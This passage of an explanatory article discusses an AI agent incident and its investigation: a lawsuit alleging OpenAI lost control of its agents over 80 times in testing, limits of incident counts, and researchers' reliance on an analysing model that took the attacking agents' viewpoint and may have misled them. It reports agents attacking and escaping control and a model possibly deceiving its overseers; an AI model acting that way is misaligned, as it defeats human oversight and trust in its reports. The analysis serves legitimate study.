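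Counts of incidents have the same weakness. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK stresses that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Even an accurate total would need to be compared with the number of runs in which an agent had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will also find more incidents, even if its models behave no worse.

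The agents' motives are uncertain for a different reason. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the attackers ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysing model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

In the experiments on o3, researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and the user, so they could tell which one it was following. A similar test here would give the research model the same tasks with a different belief about the scorer, or leave out the impossible tasks, and check whether it still attacked. But OpenAI deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it, and the investigators never got to question it.
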